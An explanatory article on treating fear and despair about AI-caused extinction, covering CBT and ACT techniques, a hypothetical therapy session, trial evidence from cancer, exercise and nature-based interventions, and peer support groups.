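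This exercise tends to go badly with people who fear extinction, because many have already spent months reading the arguments on both sides. A therapist who has read only a little about AI is unlikely to find a flaw they missed. Even if the therapist is right that the danger is small, debating AI takes up time that could be spent treating the client's insomnia. A therapist could also make the opposite mistake of accepting that doom is likely and treating despair as the natural response.

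The therapist can instead leave the probability open and ask whether the client's way of living with it is doing any good. Some clients will resist this. Rodriguez told Greenberg that part of her still felt that fear was the correct response because it was proportionate to the danger. He answered that alertness prepares the body for drastic action and is unhealthy as a permanent state. Even an Olympic athlete who cares only about winning takes rest days. Intense emotions also normally come in waves, so someone whose partner died a few days ago may get through breakfast without thinking about the death.

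Greenberg then asked Rodriguez to imagine a dial that controlled how much fear she felt, and to say where she would set it. The thought experiment comes from David Burns, who helped to popularise CBT. Burns found that patients sometimes resist treatment because they think the therapist wants to remove all their fear, and they believe some fear is right. Rodriguez said at once that she would turn hers down a long way, though not to zero. The exercise gave her a reason to want less fear without having to believe there was less danger.

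Clients can also test their thoughts about the fear itself. Someone may believe that they will miss a vital warning if they stop checking the news, that they couldn't bear an evening without knowing, or that they will stop working hard if they stop being afraid. None of these beliefs depends on how likely extinction is, and the client can test them all within a few weeks.

### What a therapist can work on instead

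Constant checking is often the easiest habit to change. For a week, the client records each check, how afraid they felt before and after, and anything they did as a result. They then choose a few reliable sources and a fixed time to read them. Jo advises against searching before bed or when anxiety is already high. Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day.

Rumination, meaning going over the same thoughts without reaching a decision, takes different techniques because people can do it without a phone. In acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which teaches people to make room for painful thoughts instead of fighting them, a client might practise saying "I'm having the thought that my children will die" instead of "My children will die". The claim may still be true, but the client has some distance from it and can turn to something else. It also helps clients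 to ask whether they have a decision to make today. If so, they make it, and otherwise they can put the subject off until a set time the next day.

Avoidance can be harder to notice. A person who expects the world to end may stop going to the dentist, put off a degree or turn down a date, and call this realism. Behavioural activation, an effective treatment for depression, deals with the behaviour directly. The client lists things they used to enjoy, predicts how enjoyable each would be now, does it anyway, and then rates how enjoyable it was. Greenberg said that people usually enjoy the activity more than they predicted. Alex could try this without deciding whether life has a meaning.

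Bad sleep makes nearly everything else harder. The usual advice is to get up at the same time every day, keep AI news out of the bedroom, and get out of bed for a while if sleep doesn't come. A client who has slept badly for months may need a full course of treatment for insomnia.

The therapist can then ask what the client wants to do with their time even if the fear stays. In ACT, clients choose actions that fit their values and carry them out even while anxious. One person may keep working on AI safety but have dinner with the family every night, while another may decide to leave the field. Rodriguez finds it helpful to plan for the cases in which her efforts could make a difference, since she can't change the outcome if humanity is doomed regardless or was never in danger.

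#### An example of one session

Hannah, a hypothetical 29-year-old policy researcher, has a P(doom) of 30%. She scores 14 on the GAD-7, sleeps about five hours a night and has stopped swimming with her sister on Saturdays. In her second session, the therapist tells her they won't discuss whether 30% is correct, and asks her to describe the previous Tuesday night in detail.

At 10:40 pm a colleague messaged her about a new AI model. She thought, "If this is the big one, I need to know now", and her fear rose to 7 out of 10. She opened X, saw that nothing terrible had happened, and felt a bit better for a few minutes. Then she came across an alarming thread, and her fear rose to 8. She read until midnight, lay awake until two and got little done on Wednesday.

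The therapist asks Hannah what she has done differently because of anything she read at night in the past month. Hannah can think of one useful article, which she could just as well have read at work. When the therapist asks where she would set the dial for her fear, she says 3, because a little fear keeps her careful.

They agree on an experiment. For a week, Hannah will leave her phone in the kitchen after 9 pm and read two chosen sources for 20 minutes each morning. She predicts in writing that her fear will stay at 9 all evening and that she will miss something she needed to know before morning. She also arranges to swim with her sister, and predicts that her enjoyment will be 2 out of 10.

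A week later, Hannah reports that the first evening was awful until about ten, when her fear began to drop. By the fifth evening it was staying at 5 or below. She missed nothing that couldn't wait, slept about an hour longer most nights, and gave the swim a 6. Her P(doom) is still 30%. Real clients often improve more slowly, or don't improve at first. If her fear had stayed at 9 every night, the therapist would have needed to try something else, and perhaps to discuss medication with Hannah's doctor.

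Therapists have used a similar approach with people who fear their cancer will return. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Fear of Cancer Recurrence* (Van de Wal, Servaes and colleagues, 2018) describes a breast cancer survivor who had seven sessions in person and one by telephone. The treatment aimed to change how she thought about her fear and what she did about it. At each session she rated how much control she felt over the fear. Her ratings rose during the therapy, but she was only one patient.

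### Trials with cancer patients

*Randomized trial of ConquerFear* (Butow, Turner and colleagues, 2017), an Australian study, is the best test of therapy for a realistic fear of cancer coming back. The participants had finished treatment for a curable cancer and were very afraid that it would return. ConquerFear treats worry about cancer as normal and doesn't try to persuade patients that they are safe. It works on beliefs that can make the worry worse, such as the idea that worrying helps you catch a recurrence early or that stress will bring the cancer back. Patients also practise moving their attention away from the threat, set goals based on their values and work on how they check themselves for signs of cancer. Almost all of these methods could apply to a person who checks AI news all day.

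Other trials involved people with advanced cancer, most of whom could expect to die of it. *Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully (CALM)* (Rodin, Lo and colleagues, 2018) tested a short therapy that covers symptoms, changes in relationships, a sense of purpose, and death. According to the cancer newspaper The ASCO Post, William Breitbart's team tested meaning-centred group therapy, in which patients try to keep or regain a sense that their lives have meaning.

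*Randomized Controlled Trial of the Meaning‐Making Intervention (MMi)* (Henry, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested three or four sessions in which patients looked back over their lives, recalled how they had coped before, and talked about their goals and the possibility of dying soon.

| Therapy | Patients | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConquerFear, five sessions | 222 survivors of curable cancer | Five sessions of relaxation training | Fear fell by 27.2 points in six months, compared with 17.8 |
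| CALM, usually three to six sessions | 305 with advanced cancer | Usual care | Less depression, by 0.23 standard deviations at three months and 0.29 at six |
| Meaning-centred group, eight sessions | 253 with advanced cancer | Supportive group therapy | Small to moderate benefits for depression, hopelessness and quality of life |
| Meaning-making, three or four sessions | 239 with newly diagnosed advanced cancer | Visits from an empathic listener, or usual care | No significant difference in sense of meaning, distress or quality of life |

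The ConquerFear figures come from The ASCO Post. The relaxation group improved about two-thirds as much as the ConquerFear group, so much of the change probably came from time, attention or relaxation. ConquerFear improved scores by about nine points more than relaxation did, on a scale that runs to 168. After six months, the difference between the groups was still significant for overall fear but not for a shorter measure of severity. Fewer than half of the people the team contacted took part, and 89% of patients had had breast cancer.

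This trial is the closest match for someone who worries about extinction and has a P(doom) of perhaps 10 or 20%. Butow and colleagues selected people for their fear of a disaster that could really happen but might well not. The trial is a poorer match for someone who considers extinction nearly certain.

CALM is closer to that second situation, since about two-thirds of the patients had died within a year of the trial's end. Its average effect was small, at 1.3 points on the PHQ-9 after six months, but many patients weren't depressed at the start, so they had little room to improve. Among those who began with a score of at least 8, the odds of recovering by six months were about three times as high with CALM as with usual care. Patients with moderate anxiety about death also became less distressed about it, by 0.68 standard deviations at six months, while those with the most or least death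 anxiety showed no benefit. These subgroups were small, so the results could easily be due to chance. Patients also knew which treatment they were getting, and the comparison group didn't get the same amount of attention.

Later trials of CALM found much larger benefits, though these may be overstated. *Effectiveness of Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully Therapy on Health‐Related Outcomes* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 11 trials, nine of them from China, and found average improvements of 1.06 standard deviations in anxiety and 0.65 in depression. Results varied enormously between trials, and Zhang and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low. In trials that used the GAD-7 for anxiety or the PHQ-9 for depression, the effects were only about 0.14 and 0.13 respectively, and neither was statistically significant. The three trials that measured fear of recurrence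 did not show a clear benefit either.

The meaning-centred group therapy was tested against a stronger comparison than CALM was, because the comparison patients also met in a group with a therapist. When Breitbart's team analysed everyone who had joined, rather than only those who attended at least three sessions, the benefits for depression, hopelessness and quality of life remained, but there was no clear benefit for anxiety. This suggests that this kind of therapy may suit Alex, who can't see the point of anything, better than Bella, who is frightened.

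Henry and colleagues' result suggests that talking about meaning does not always help people who face death. Their therapists were trained professionals, while the listeners had no background in health care and avoided discussing meaning. Patients who saw the therapists did no better than patients who saw the listeners or patients who saw neither. In a large trial cited by *Psychotherapeutic Approach for Advanced Illness*, ordinary CBT did not relieve depression in people with advanced disease.

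### When a whole community shares the fear

A cancer patient usually goes home to people who don't have cancer. They may be frightened for her, but they can talk about other things, and most of them will outlive her. She can write letters to her children or put her finances in order. Preparing for the end of life was one of the clearest benefits of CALM, but a person who expects everyone to die can't prepare in this way because nobody would be left to benefit.

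Oncologists can also give cancer survivors an approximate risk of recurrence and a schedule of scans, which makes it fairly easy to tell sensible checking from excessive checking. Nobody can write such a schedule for AI. In the existential-risk community, following every development may also win a person respect or be part of their job. If Hannah puts her phone in the kitchen at nine, her colleagues may keep messaging each other until midnight, and she may feel irresponsible or left out. Her therapist might therefore suggest that she agree on quiet hours with her team.

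A shared fear has advantages too. Hannah doesn't have to persuade her friends that the danger is real, and some of them show her that a person can have a high P(doom) and a good life. Unlike most cancer patients, she can also work on the threat itself, which some respondents to Greenberg's survey found calming. But the chance to help also makes Rodriguez feel guilty when she rests, whereas few cancer patients feel guilty for not working on a cure.

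### Rethink Wellbeing's peer-guided groups

Rethink Wellbeing offers effective altruists groups in which peers rather than therapists guide members through psychological exercises. These groups could suit people like Bella, since other members are unlikely to find her fear bizarre. They should also cost less than individual therapy and reach more people.

The organisation also claims that its groups make participants more productive. This is plausible, because people who sleep better and worry less usually get more done. But people tend to join such a programme when things are going unusually badly, and many would have improved somewhat without it, so a simple before-and-after comparison can be misleading. In the ConquerFear trial, treated patients improved by 27 points, about three times the therapy's advantage over relaxation. Participants' own estimates of their productivity are also unreliable,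 particularly if they like the group and want it to succeed.

A randomised trial that compared participants with people on a waiting list would be a fairer test, if the results included people who dropped out. It should measure anxiety, depression and sleep as well as hours worked, because Dmitry could have reported a large gain in productivity in the month before he burned out.

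## Trials of exercise, time outdoors and group recreation

No published trial seems to have tested exercise, time outdoors or group recreation in people worried about extinction. The evidence comes from patients with depression, office workers, students and nursing home residents, and it covers depression much better than anxiety. The activities, such as running, gardening and sailing, have nothing to do with AI. Meeting to talk about AI is a different kind of help, even if the same people attend.

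### How such activities might help

Behavioural activation, which gets people with depression to take up enjoyable activities again, assumes that low mood and inactivity make each other worse. Someone who feels low stops playing the piano and seeing friends, so fewer pleasant things happen to them, and their mood sinks further. The treatment starts with activity because most people can decide to play the piano for ten minutes, whereas deciding to feel better rarely works. The person first spends a week recording what they do and how they feel. They then choose a few activities that lift their mood, or once did, and schedule the easiest ones for a definite day and time. They do them whether or not they feel like it. If they don't manage one, they make the next step smaller.

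Behavioural activation for people who expect extinction can start with activities that are rewarding the same day. Someone who sees no point in a law degree can still enjoy five-a-side football.

Activities may also interrupt rumination. A climber looking for the next hold has little attention left for AI forecasts. But the evidence for this mechanism is thin. *Effect of exercise for depression* (Noetel, Sanders et al., 2024) found only a few trials that had examined why exercise helps. In one, aerobic exercise and yoga relieved depression because participants ruminated less. In another, yoga worked by making people kinder to themselves, not by reducing rumination or helping them tolerate uncertainty. The second result is a little discouraging for people with extinction worry, many of whom probably struggle with uncertainty.

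These activities may also help mental health by improving sleep. Exercise tires people out, a morning walk gives them daylight and a reason to get up on time, and an evening class keeps them off their phones for an hour or two.

Group activities can also give people a sense of belonging. *Developing Scotland's First Green Health Prescription Pathway*, about a scheme that refers patients to outdoor programmes, reports that health alone doesn't motivate everyone and that many people come mainly for the company. A safety researcher who plays in a local orchestra, for example, has friends who know her as a cellist and will talk about things other than AI.

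Greenberg told Rodriguez that people often open social media to rest or get away from a problem, but the news leaves them tense and they later regret the time. He suggested replacing scrolling with a "glad you did it" activity, which meets the same need without the regret. Walking the dog or phoning a friend might work. The common mistake is to choose a replacement that meets a different need. Rodriguez said she would be tempted to replace scrolling with work, which is useful but isn't rest, so a tired person would soon be scrolling again.

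Greenberg said that early readers of his book kept calling this idea a breakthrough, which is weak evidence that it works. In a small Dutch experiment that came closer to testing it, thirty allotment gardeners did a stressful task and then either gardened or read magazines. Gardening restored positive feelings more than reading did, but it didn't reduce negative feelings significantly more. The participants already loved gardening, so the benefit may have come more from doing something they loved than from gardening itself.

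### Exercise

Researchers have tested exercise far more than any other recreation, mainly as a treatment for depression. The newest review from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, is *Exercise for depression* (Clegg, Hill and colleagues, 2026). It covers 73 randomised trials with nearly 5,000 adults. Across the 57 trials that compared exercise with no treatment or an inactive control, people who exercised were on average 0.67 standard deviations less depressed at the end of treatment (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.82).

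Many of these trials were weak. Only 22 of the 73 properly concealed which group the next volunteer would join, so in the others a recruiter could have steered volunteers who seemed more likely to improve towards exercise. Only 31 analysed everyone in the group they were assigned to, and only 23 used assessors who didn't know who had exercised. In the seven trials that did all three, the benefit was 0.46, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.88, so the true effect could be large or close to zero.

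That is still better than the corresponding result in the 2013 version of the review. Cochrane's *Is exercise effective for treating depression?* gives it as 0.18, from six trials, with a confidence interval that included no benefit. The seven trials in the new analysis have fewer participants than those six had (447 compared with 464), so the new set can't simply be the old one with one good trial added. An estimate that more than doubles when the selection of trials changes isn't very secure.

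Exercise did about as well as psychological therapy in ten trials, and about as well as antidepressants in five. The largest trial that *The Roles of Exercise and Yoga in Ameliorating Depression* describes assigned 946 outpatients to 12 weeks of exercise, cognitive behavioural therapy over the internet, or usual care. The paper reports that supervised exercise three times a week beat usual care and matched the internet therapy.

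#### Which kind of exercise

Noetel and colleagues used a network meta-analysis, which can compare treatments that no trial has compared directly. For example, it can estimate how yoga compares with jogging from trials that tested each against a waiting list. The analysis included 218 studies and 14,170 people with depression. The table shows each treatment's advantage over "active" controls, which included usual care, placebo tablets and stretching.

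| Treatment | People who received it | Advantage in standard deviations (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dance | 107 | 0.96 (0.56 to 1.36) |
| Walking or jogging | 1,210 | 0.63 (0.46 to 0.80) |
| Yoga | 1,047 | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.73) |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 712 | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.75) |
| Strength training | 643 | 0.49 (0.29 to 0.69) |
| Relaxation | 234 | 0.44 (0.16 to 0.71) |
| Mixed aerobic exercise | 1,286 | 0.43 (0.25 to 0.61) |
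| Tai chi or qigong | 343 | 0.42 (0.21 to 0.65) |
| SSRIs (a common type of antidepressant) | 432 | 0.26 (0.01 to 0.50) |
| Advice to be more active | 256 | 0.07 (−0.16 to 0.30) |

The order of this ranking is uncertain, because most of the intervals overlap and dance's first place is based on only 107 people, most of them young women. Only one of the 218 studies met Cochrane's standard for a low risk of bias, so the analysis could not rely on low-bias trials alone. Noetel and colleagues rated their confidence in the result for walking or jogging as low, and for the other kinds of exercise as very low.

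The two reviews also disagree about which intensity and type of exercise work best. In the network meta-analysis, vigorous exercise worked better than gentle exercise. Cochrane's press release, *Exercise to treat depression yields similar results to therapy and antidepressants*, says that light to moderate exercise may be better, with the greatest improvement after 13 to 36 sessions. It also ranks strength training and mixed programmes above aerobic exercise alone, whereas walking or jogging did slightly better than either in the network meta-analysis. Given these disagreements, someone who likes swimming has no good reason to switch to jogging.

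A definite plan may matter more than the type of exercise. Advice to be more active had almost no effect, and programmes that gave participants less choice tended to work better (an effect size of 0.75 compared with 0.28, though the intervals overlapped). Noetel and colleagues suggest that people with depression may benefit from clear direction because they may not choose anything challenging enough on their own. Inviting someone who is low to an activity at a set time and place may therefore help more than suggesting they get some exercise.

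People already in treatment could gain less from exercise than these figures suggest. *Sport and exercise as medicine in the prevention and treatment of depression* points out that exercise may work partly through the same mechanisms as medication and therapy, so their benefits may not simply add up. In the network meta-analysis, exercise combined with an SSRI had an advantage of 0.55, about twice that of an SSRI alone but no more than yoga alone.

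#### Anxiety, students and people who live far from a group

Most people with extinction worry are presumably more anxious than depressed, so the evidence on anxiety matters more for them. Exercise seems to help with anxiety nearly as much as with depression. *Effect of exercise on depression and anxiety symptoms* combined 81 meta-analyses published up to July 2025 and found that exercise reduced anxiety by 0.47 standard deviations and depression by 0.61. Combining meta-analyses can count the same trial more than once, and it doesn't correct for weaknesses in the original trials.

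The reported benefit is much larger for university students. In *Comparative effects of exercise modalities on depression, anxiety, and stress*, exercise reduced students' depressive symptoms by 1.07 standard deviations across 21 studies. That would be about twice the effect of therapy in the network, which is hard to believe, and the results varied enormously between studies. Sessions of 30 to 59 minutes had the largest effect.

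A person who lives far from any suitable group could try an online exercise programme. *Internet-based exercise interventions for the treatment of depression and anxiety* found an average benefit of 0.53 for depression in 11 trials with 1,066 people. It estimated that a new trial could find anything from a very large benefit (1.48) to moderate harm (−0.42). Some of these programmes probably work well and others hardly at all, so the average is a poor guide to how well a particular programme works.

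### What half a standard deviation means for a patient

Many of these effects are close to 0.5, which is easier to judge in points on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. If the standard deviation is 5, then:

0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points

If the comparison group finishes with an average score of 10, the exercise group finishes with 7.5.

Whether a patient would notice the benefit depends on how much people in the comparison group improved. Noetel and colleagues defined the smallest improvement that matters as half a standard deviation of the change in patients' scores. They calculated that a patient has to improve by 1.16 standard deviations from start to finish to reach it, or 5.8 points here. The 5.8 points include any improvement that would have happened anyway, while the 2.5 points come on top of it. Patients in the active control groups improved by 0.95 standard deviations, and patients on waiting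 lists by about 0.60.

| Comparison group | Its own improvement | Improvement with an extra 2.5 points | Smallest improvement that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active control | 4.8 points | 7.3 points | 5.8 points |
| Waiting list | 3.0 points | 5.5 points | 5.8 points |

An advantage of 0.5 over an active control therefore takes the average patient comfortably past the threshold, while the same advantage over a waiting list leaves them just short. The threshold is a statistical rule of thumb and wasn't derived by asking each patient what they noticed. Patients also vary, so in a group that gains 2.5 points on average, some may gain 8 and others nothing.

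Many people who fear extinction would have less room to improve on this scale because their scores are already low. Someone who starts at 4 can't improve by 5.8 points. The GAD-7, or a count of evenings lost to worry, would be a better measure for them.

### Time outdoors

Going outside often combines nature with exercise, company and a break from screens, so it is hard to tell which of them causes any effect. Attention restoration theory, developed by the psychologists Rachel and Stephen Kaplan, is one of several proposed explanations of how nature itself might help. According to the theory, work and city traffic tire people by requiring deliberate concentration, whereas leaves and water hold attention gently and let the capacity to concentrate recover. An AI researcher who has spent ten hours reading code seems likely to benefit in this way, as do other people with desk jobs.

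*Nature-based outdoor activities for mental and physical health* (Coventry, Brown and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 50 studies of activities such as gardening, outdoor exercise and forest bathing (spending quiet, attentive time among trees). These activities reduced low mood by 0.64 standard deviations in eight randomised trials and anxiety by 0.94 in five, though the confidence interval for anxiety almost reached zero. The anxiety results were also inconsistent. Two trials that compared a single forest walk with a city walk found a very large but very uncertain average reduction, while in two small gardening trials the gardeners ended up slightly more anxious than the comparison group.

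Sixteen of the 50 studies had no comparison group and only measured people before and after the activity. They found improvements much like those in the trials. But as the PHQ-9 example shows, patients with depression may improve by 3 to 5 points without the activity, and a programme that measures only its own members could report that improvement as its own effect. This is a practical problem in the United Kingdom, which has invested heavily in nature-based social prescribing, where health and community workers refer people to organised outdoor activities.

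*Effect of nature prescriptions on cardiometabolic and mental health, and physical activity* (2023) reviewed studies of programmes of this kind. All the studies had a comparison group, but not all were randomised. It found reductions of 0.50 for depression and 0.57 for anxiety, and participants walked about 900 more steps a day. The mental benefits came mainly from programmes involving social professionals, perhaps because they were better at getting people to meet each other. Programmes involving health professionals did more for blood pressure and walking. Most of the studies had a moderate to high risk of bias.

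The most recent review is less encouraging about the quality of the trials. Heinen-Stach, Herbold and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of nature-based interventions on mental health*, included only randomised trials that compared a nature activity with something else. Of 47 trials, 17 found a clear advantage for the nature activity on at least one measure of mental health, 15 found a partial one, and 11 found none. The reviewers rated 39 trials at high risk of bias and none at low risk.

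Coventry's team had rated most of its randomised trials as low risk. The two teams' ratings differ largely because they counted different things. Coventry and colleagues didn't assess whether participants knew which activity they were getting, because outdoor trials can't hide it. Heinen-Stach and colleagues marked trials down for relying on how participants who knew their activity said they felt. The stricter rating is the better guide here, because people who know they are in the nature group may report feeling better simply because they expect to.

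#### The same walk in two places

Some trials give both groups a walk and vary only the place. Gregory Bratman and colleagues sent 60 young adults from the San Francisco Bay Area on a 50-minute walk, half of them in a natural setting and half in a city. Afterwards the nature walkers did better on anxiety, rumination and negative feelings. Many AI safety workers live in the region, and rumination troubles many of them. But the experiment tested only a single walk, in healthy people.

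Longer trials have given mixed results. In one British trial, 50 people with depression or anxiety walked for half an hour a day for five days. Those who walked in nature gained much more in wellbeing than those who walked in a town, and they were still ahead at a later follow-up. In another British trial, 104 students with sleep problems took the same kind of daily walk for a week, and nature made no difference to their mood. The people in the first trial walked in groups and the students walked alone, which might explain the different results, but so might many other factors.

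#### Office workers and burnout

A few trials recruited people with ordinary office jobs, who probably resemble AI safety workers more than hospital patients do. In one, university employees in China spent half an hour of their lunch break in a garden for ten days, while colleagues took their usual break. The garden group improved more on measures of anxiety (GAD-7) and depression (PHQ-9), and its advantage in perceived stress lasted until the follow-up. Average anxiety was only mild at the start, so even people who aren't ill may benefit.

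In Belgium, 49 provincial employees either joined two group walks a week for three weeks or carried on as normal. The walkers' average burnout score fell from 58.1 to 54.5 by the end and to 48.5 three weeks later, while the others' scores barely changed. The walks took three to four hours a week. If employers gave people that time off, some of the benefit may have come from working less.

A Danish trial of people too stressed to work compared therapy in a forest garden with cognitive behavioural therapy. Both groups improved by similar amounts and kept the improvement for a year. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how many would have recovered just from being away from their jobs.

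### Separating the company from the activity

A weekly hike with friends might help because of the exercise, being outdoors or the company. If the company accounts for most of the benefit, people who hate exercise could gain about as much from a board games evening.

Patients with depression who exercised in groups improved about as much as those who exercised alone (by 1.16 and 1.10 standard deviations, respectively, from start to finish). Yoga worked better in groups, whereas strength training and mixed aerobic exercise worked better alone. Some of the trials used social support as a control condition, and those patients improved about as much as patients who took a placebo tablet. However, support arranged by a researcher is a poor proxy for friendship. Most patients who exercised alone presumably had some friends and family already, so the comparison with group exercise is weak evidence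 about isolated people.

A trial of 150 nursing home residents in Taiwan had a more positive result for loneliness. Those who gardened together for two hours a week became less lonely over eight weeks, while those who kept to their usual leisure activities became slightly lonelier. The comparison group's depression also got considerably worse, for no obvious reason, so the trial may overstate the benefit of gardening. In another trial, 96 nursing home residents either gardened or took part in social activities without plants. The gardeners became happier, but the two groups did not differ significantly in depression. Since both groups had company, this could be because company accounts for much of the benefit, or because neither activity affected depression.

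Comparisons between two group hobbies also leave the cause of any improvement unclear. In a Saudi trial, 32 women joined either a gardening group or an art therapy group, and stress fell a great deal in both. Both groups gave the women company, an absorbing task and somewhere to be twice a week, any of which may have helped. Or the women may have signed up at a stressful time that would have passed anyway.

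A Finnish trial tested outdoor group meetings for people already receiving treatment for depression. For 12 weeks, 59 people had a weekly 90-minute meeting in a park as well as their usual care, and 77 had only their usual care. Compared with usual care alone, the meetings reduced general distress by 0.42 standard deviations, but depression by only 0.16, which could easily be due to chance.

To separate the ingredients, researchers could assign people with extinction worry to one of four groups:

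- walking together once a week
- walking alone for the same length of time
- meeting indoors to play board games
- waiting three months before choosing any of these.

Comparing the first two groups would show what company adds to a walk, and comparing the first with the third would show what walking outdoors adds to meeting other people. The organisers would need to ask the groups that meet not to discuss AI, or the trial would also be testing the effect of talking about it. The trial would have to be fairly large. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16 ÷ d² people to detect a standardised mean difference of d reliably. That is 64 people per group, or 256 in all, for a difference of 0.5, and about 180 per group for a difference of 0.3. With 25 people per group, as in the five-day British trial, researchers can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 or more. When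 a small trial does detect an effect, the estimate tends to be too large.

### Expectations, waiting lists and who takes part

Participants in these trials know which activity they are doing, and the main result in most of the trials is their own report of how they feel. This can bias the results, because people who have given up their Saturdays for a hiking group want it to have been worthwhile. Clegg and colleagues judged every exercise trial they reviewed to be at high risk of this kind of bias. Researchers could reduce it by comparing two activities that participants expect to be equally helpful, or by not telling participants which one the trial is designed to test. A relaxation group would be a good comparison, since relaxation did about as well as several kinds of exercise in the network.

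Almost any activity looks more effective when it is compared with a waiting list. In the network, patients on waiting lists ended up 0.35 standard deviations worse off than patients in active control groups. A hiking club that helped no more than a placebo tablet would therefore appear 1.75 points better on the PHQ-9 than a waiting list. People on waiting lists may do worse because they are disappointed, or because they put off doing anything else about their problem while they wait for help.

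People who don't benefit from an activity may stop coming, and researchers who analyse only those who stayed will then overestimate the benefit. Heinen-Stach and colleagues criticised several outdoor trials because many participants dropped out and the researchers didn't explain how they had handled the missing results. The odds of dropping out were nearly half as high for strength training and yoga as for active controls, so people seem to tolerate both well. However, some people who stay in a trial fill in every questionnaire but skip the exercise sessions. Injuries and worsening depression were uncommon.

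Who volunteers may be the hardest problem in applying these results to extinction worry. People who sign up for a trial of outdoor exercise are at least willing to try it, while someone who has concluded that nothing matters, or that every free hour should go to AI safety, may never reply to the advertisement. The trials show roughly what happens when willing people go running, but not whether an invitation will persuade a despairing or overworked person to take part. Commenting on the review, Clegg said that exercise "works well for some people, but not for everyone", and that it's important to find something a person is willing and able to keep doing.

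### Whether relief lasts while the threat remains

Most patients in the exercise trials weren't expecting a catastrophe. Their circumstances may have improved for reasons unrelated to exercise, whereas for someone who fears AI, the news could get worse over a twelve-week running course.

Two trials involved people facing a real threat. In Iceland, 90 students took a 40-minute walk in nature, walked on a treadmill or watched a video of nature, once at a quiet time of year and once during exams. They had more negative feelings during exams, but those feelings fell after all three activities in both periods. The walk in nature improved positive feelings the most. In China, 36 patients with chronic heart failure, a disease that often shortens life, walked in a forest or a city for four days, and the forest walkers ended in a better mood. These trials suggest that people can get some relief while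 the danger is still there. But exams end within weeks, the patients walked for only four days, and neither trial tested whether people became less afraid of the threat.

In a longer trial, 51 Swedish stroke patients had ten weeks of garden therapy and 50 had standard care. Anxiety and depression were no lower with garden therapy, either at the end of treatment or 14 months after the trial began.

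The evidence on lasting benefit is mixed, even for people who face no continuing threat. Nine exercise trials in the Cochrane review had long-term results. Their average benefit was 0.53, but the interval ran from slight harm to a very large benefit. Noetel and colleagues found no sign that the effect faded within six months. Only 16 of the 47 outdoor trials followed people up, and half of those still found an advantage for nature.

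For extinction worry, a regular activity seems a better choice than a short course. A course can't do much about a frightening announcement that comes months after it ends, but a swimming club that still meets every week gives people something to do other than read about it. People can also enjoy the swimming even if they stay just as worried, whereas a tablet that doesn't work offers no such benefit.

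Exercise can also become a safety behaviour. Someone who runs only when the fear becomes unbearable may come to believe that they couldn't have stood it without running, and would then struggle if an injury stopped them. Running at a fixed time, such as every Tuesday, avoids most of this because the person runs whether or not they are afraid.

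## Groups that meet to talk about the threat or to campaign against it

Some people who fear a catastrophe meet to talk about how they feel or to try to prevent the disaster. Unlike a swimming club, which gives a frightened person a break from AI, these groups focus on the threat. The company may make the fear easier to bear, but talking about it may make it worse.

### Groups that meet to talk

The Undenial Club advertises a monthly discussion for people who want to manage their emotions about extinction from AI. Its organiser, Ori Nagel, trained in San Francisco in peer support, meaning help from people with a similar experience who aren't acting as professionals. The first meeting was to be about denial, and Nagel wrote that it wouldn't be a debate about timelines or who was right. The club cancelled at least one in-person meeting in San Francisco and also advertised meetings by video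 on PauseAI's Discord server.

In the invitation, Nagel quotes Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within twenty years at 10%, and Yudkowsky, who tells people they are "walking dead". Nagel compares these projections to a diagnosis of terminal cancer, but only Yudkowsky's is much like one. Someone with a P(doom) of 10% could leave gloomier than their own estimate warrants, and the rule against debate would make objecting awkward. But the rule also lets people admit they're frightened without having to defend an estimate.

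Other small efforts include the AI Feelings Circle and *Heaven, Hell, and Mechanics*, an event on existential risk and wellbeing. The circle helps people put their emotions about AI into words and encourages them to start their own circles. The event's organiser had struggled with the subject for three years and wanted to share what had helped.

An older group shows how such meetings can go wrong. Seattle Weekly's *Human Extinction Support Groups Offer Solace to Those Who Think We’re Doomed* describes an Extinction Support Group that began monthly meetings in Tacoma, near Seattle, in 2014. Bud Nye and a few others founded it after reading Guy McPherson, an academic who argued that climate change would soon drive humans extinct. Climate scientists generally reject that forecast. Between seven and 70 people came to each meeting. They spent the first half on how to grow their own food, for those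 who hoped to delay the collapse, and the second half on their feelings.

April Morrow joined because she was under stress, and by 2015 she was helping other members, which she said let her cope. But she and Nye left that year. The group had become more interested in fixing or outlasting climate change than in emotional support, and Morrow found the emotional part "very, very depressing" because people talked about doom instead of how to make the most of the time left. Josh Diamond, who had been to a handful of the meetings, later tried to host one in Seattle, but only his partner and a close friend would commit to coming.

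Climate cafés take their format from death cafés, where strangers talk about dying over tea and cake. Jess Pepper started the first one in Scotland in 2015, and the Climate Psychology Alliance, a British association of therapists and researchers, later developed a version focused on feelings. A facilitator welcomes a small group, and people say how climate change affects them. There are no speakers, and nobody is supposed to give advice or plan a campaign.

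Joanna Macy, an American scholar of Buddhism, began leading workshops on despair about nuclear weapons in the late 1970s. She believed that people who suppress their fear for the world go numb, and that expressing it with others frees them to act. In her later workshops, known as the Work That Reconnects, participants first say what they are grateful for, then express their pain for the world, look at their situation in a new way and decide what to do next. In one exercise, people take turns entering a circle, where they pick up a stone for fear, dry leaves for grief, a stick for anger or an empty bowl for emptiness, and speak about that feeling.

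Raymond Arnold created the rationalists' Secular Solstice in New York in 2011, and volunteers now organise it in several cities each winter. People sing and listen to speeches while the lights gradually go out. The darkest part of the evening deals with death and the possibility that humanity won't survive. Then the lights return and the songs become more hopeful, which limits how long anyone is left in despair. But a yearly ceremony can't do much for people who are lonely during the rest of the year.

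None of these groups seems to have published measurements of how people felt before and after taking part.

### Evaluations of groups for climate distress

There is slightly more research on groups for people distressed about climate change. *A Scoping Review of Interventions for the Treatment of Eco-Anxiety*, from 2021, found only two evaluations of interventions. Büchs, Hinton and Smith studied Carbon Conversations, a British programme in which small groups discuss climate change and plan how to cut their own emissions. Gillespie studied a group that worked with its members' dreams. In both, hearing other people's views helped participants with their feelings, and they became more willing to act on climate change. However, Gillespie wasn't a neutral judge, because she wrote as a member of the group ("we felt better equipped"). Greater willingness to act also doesn't necessarily mean that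 participants were less anxious.

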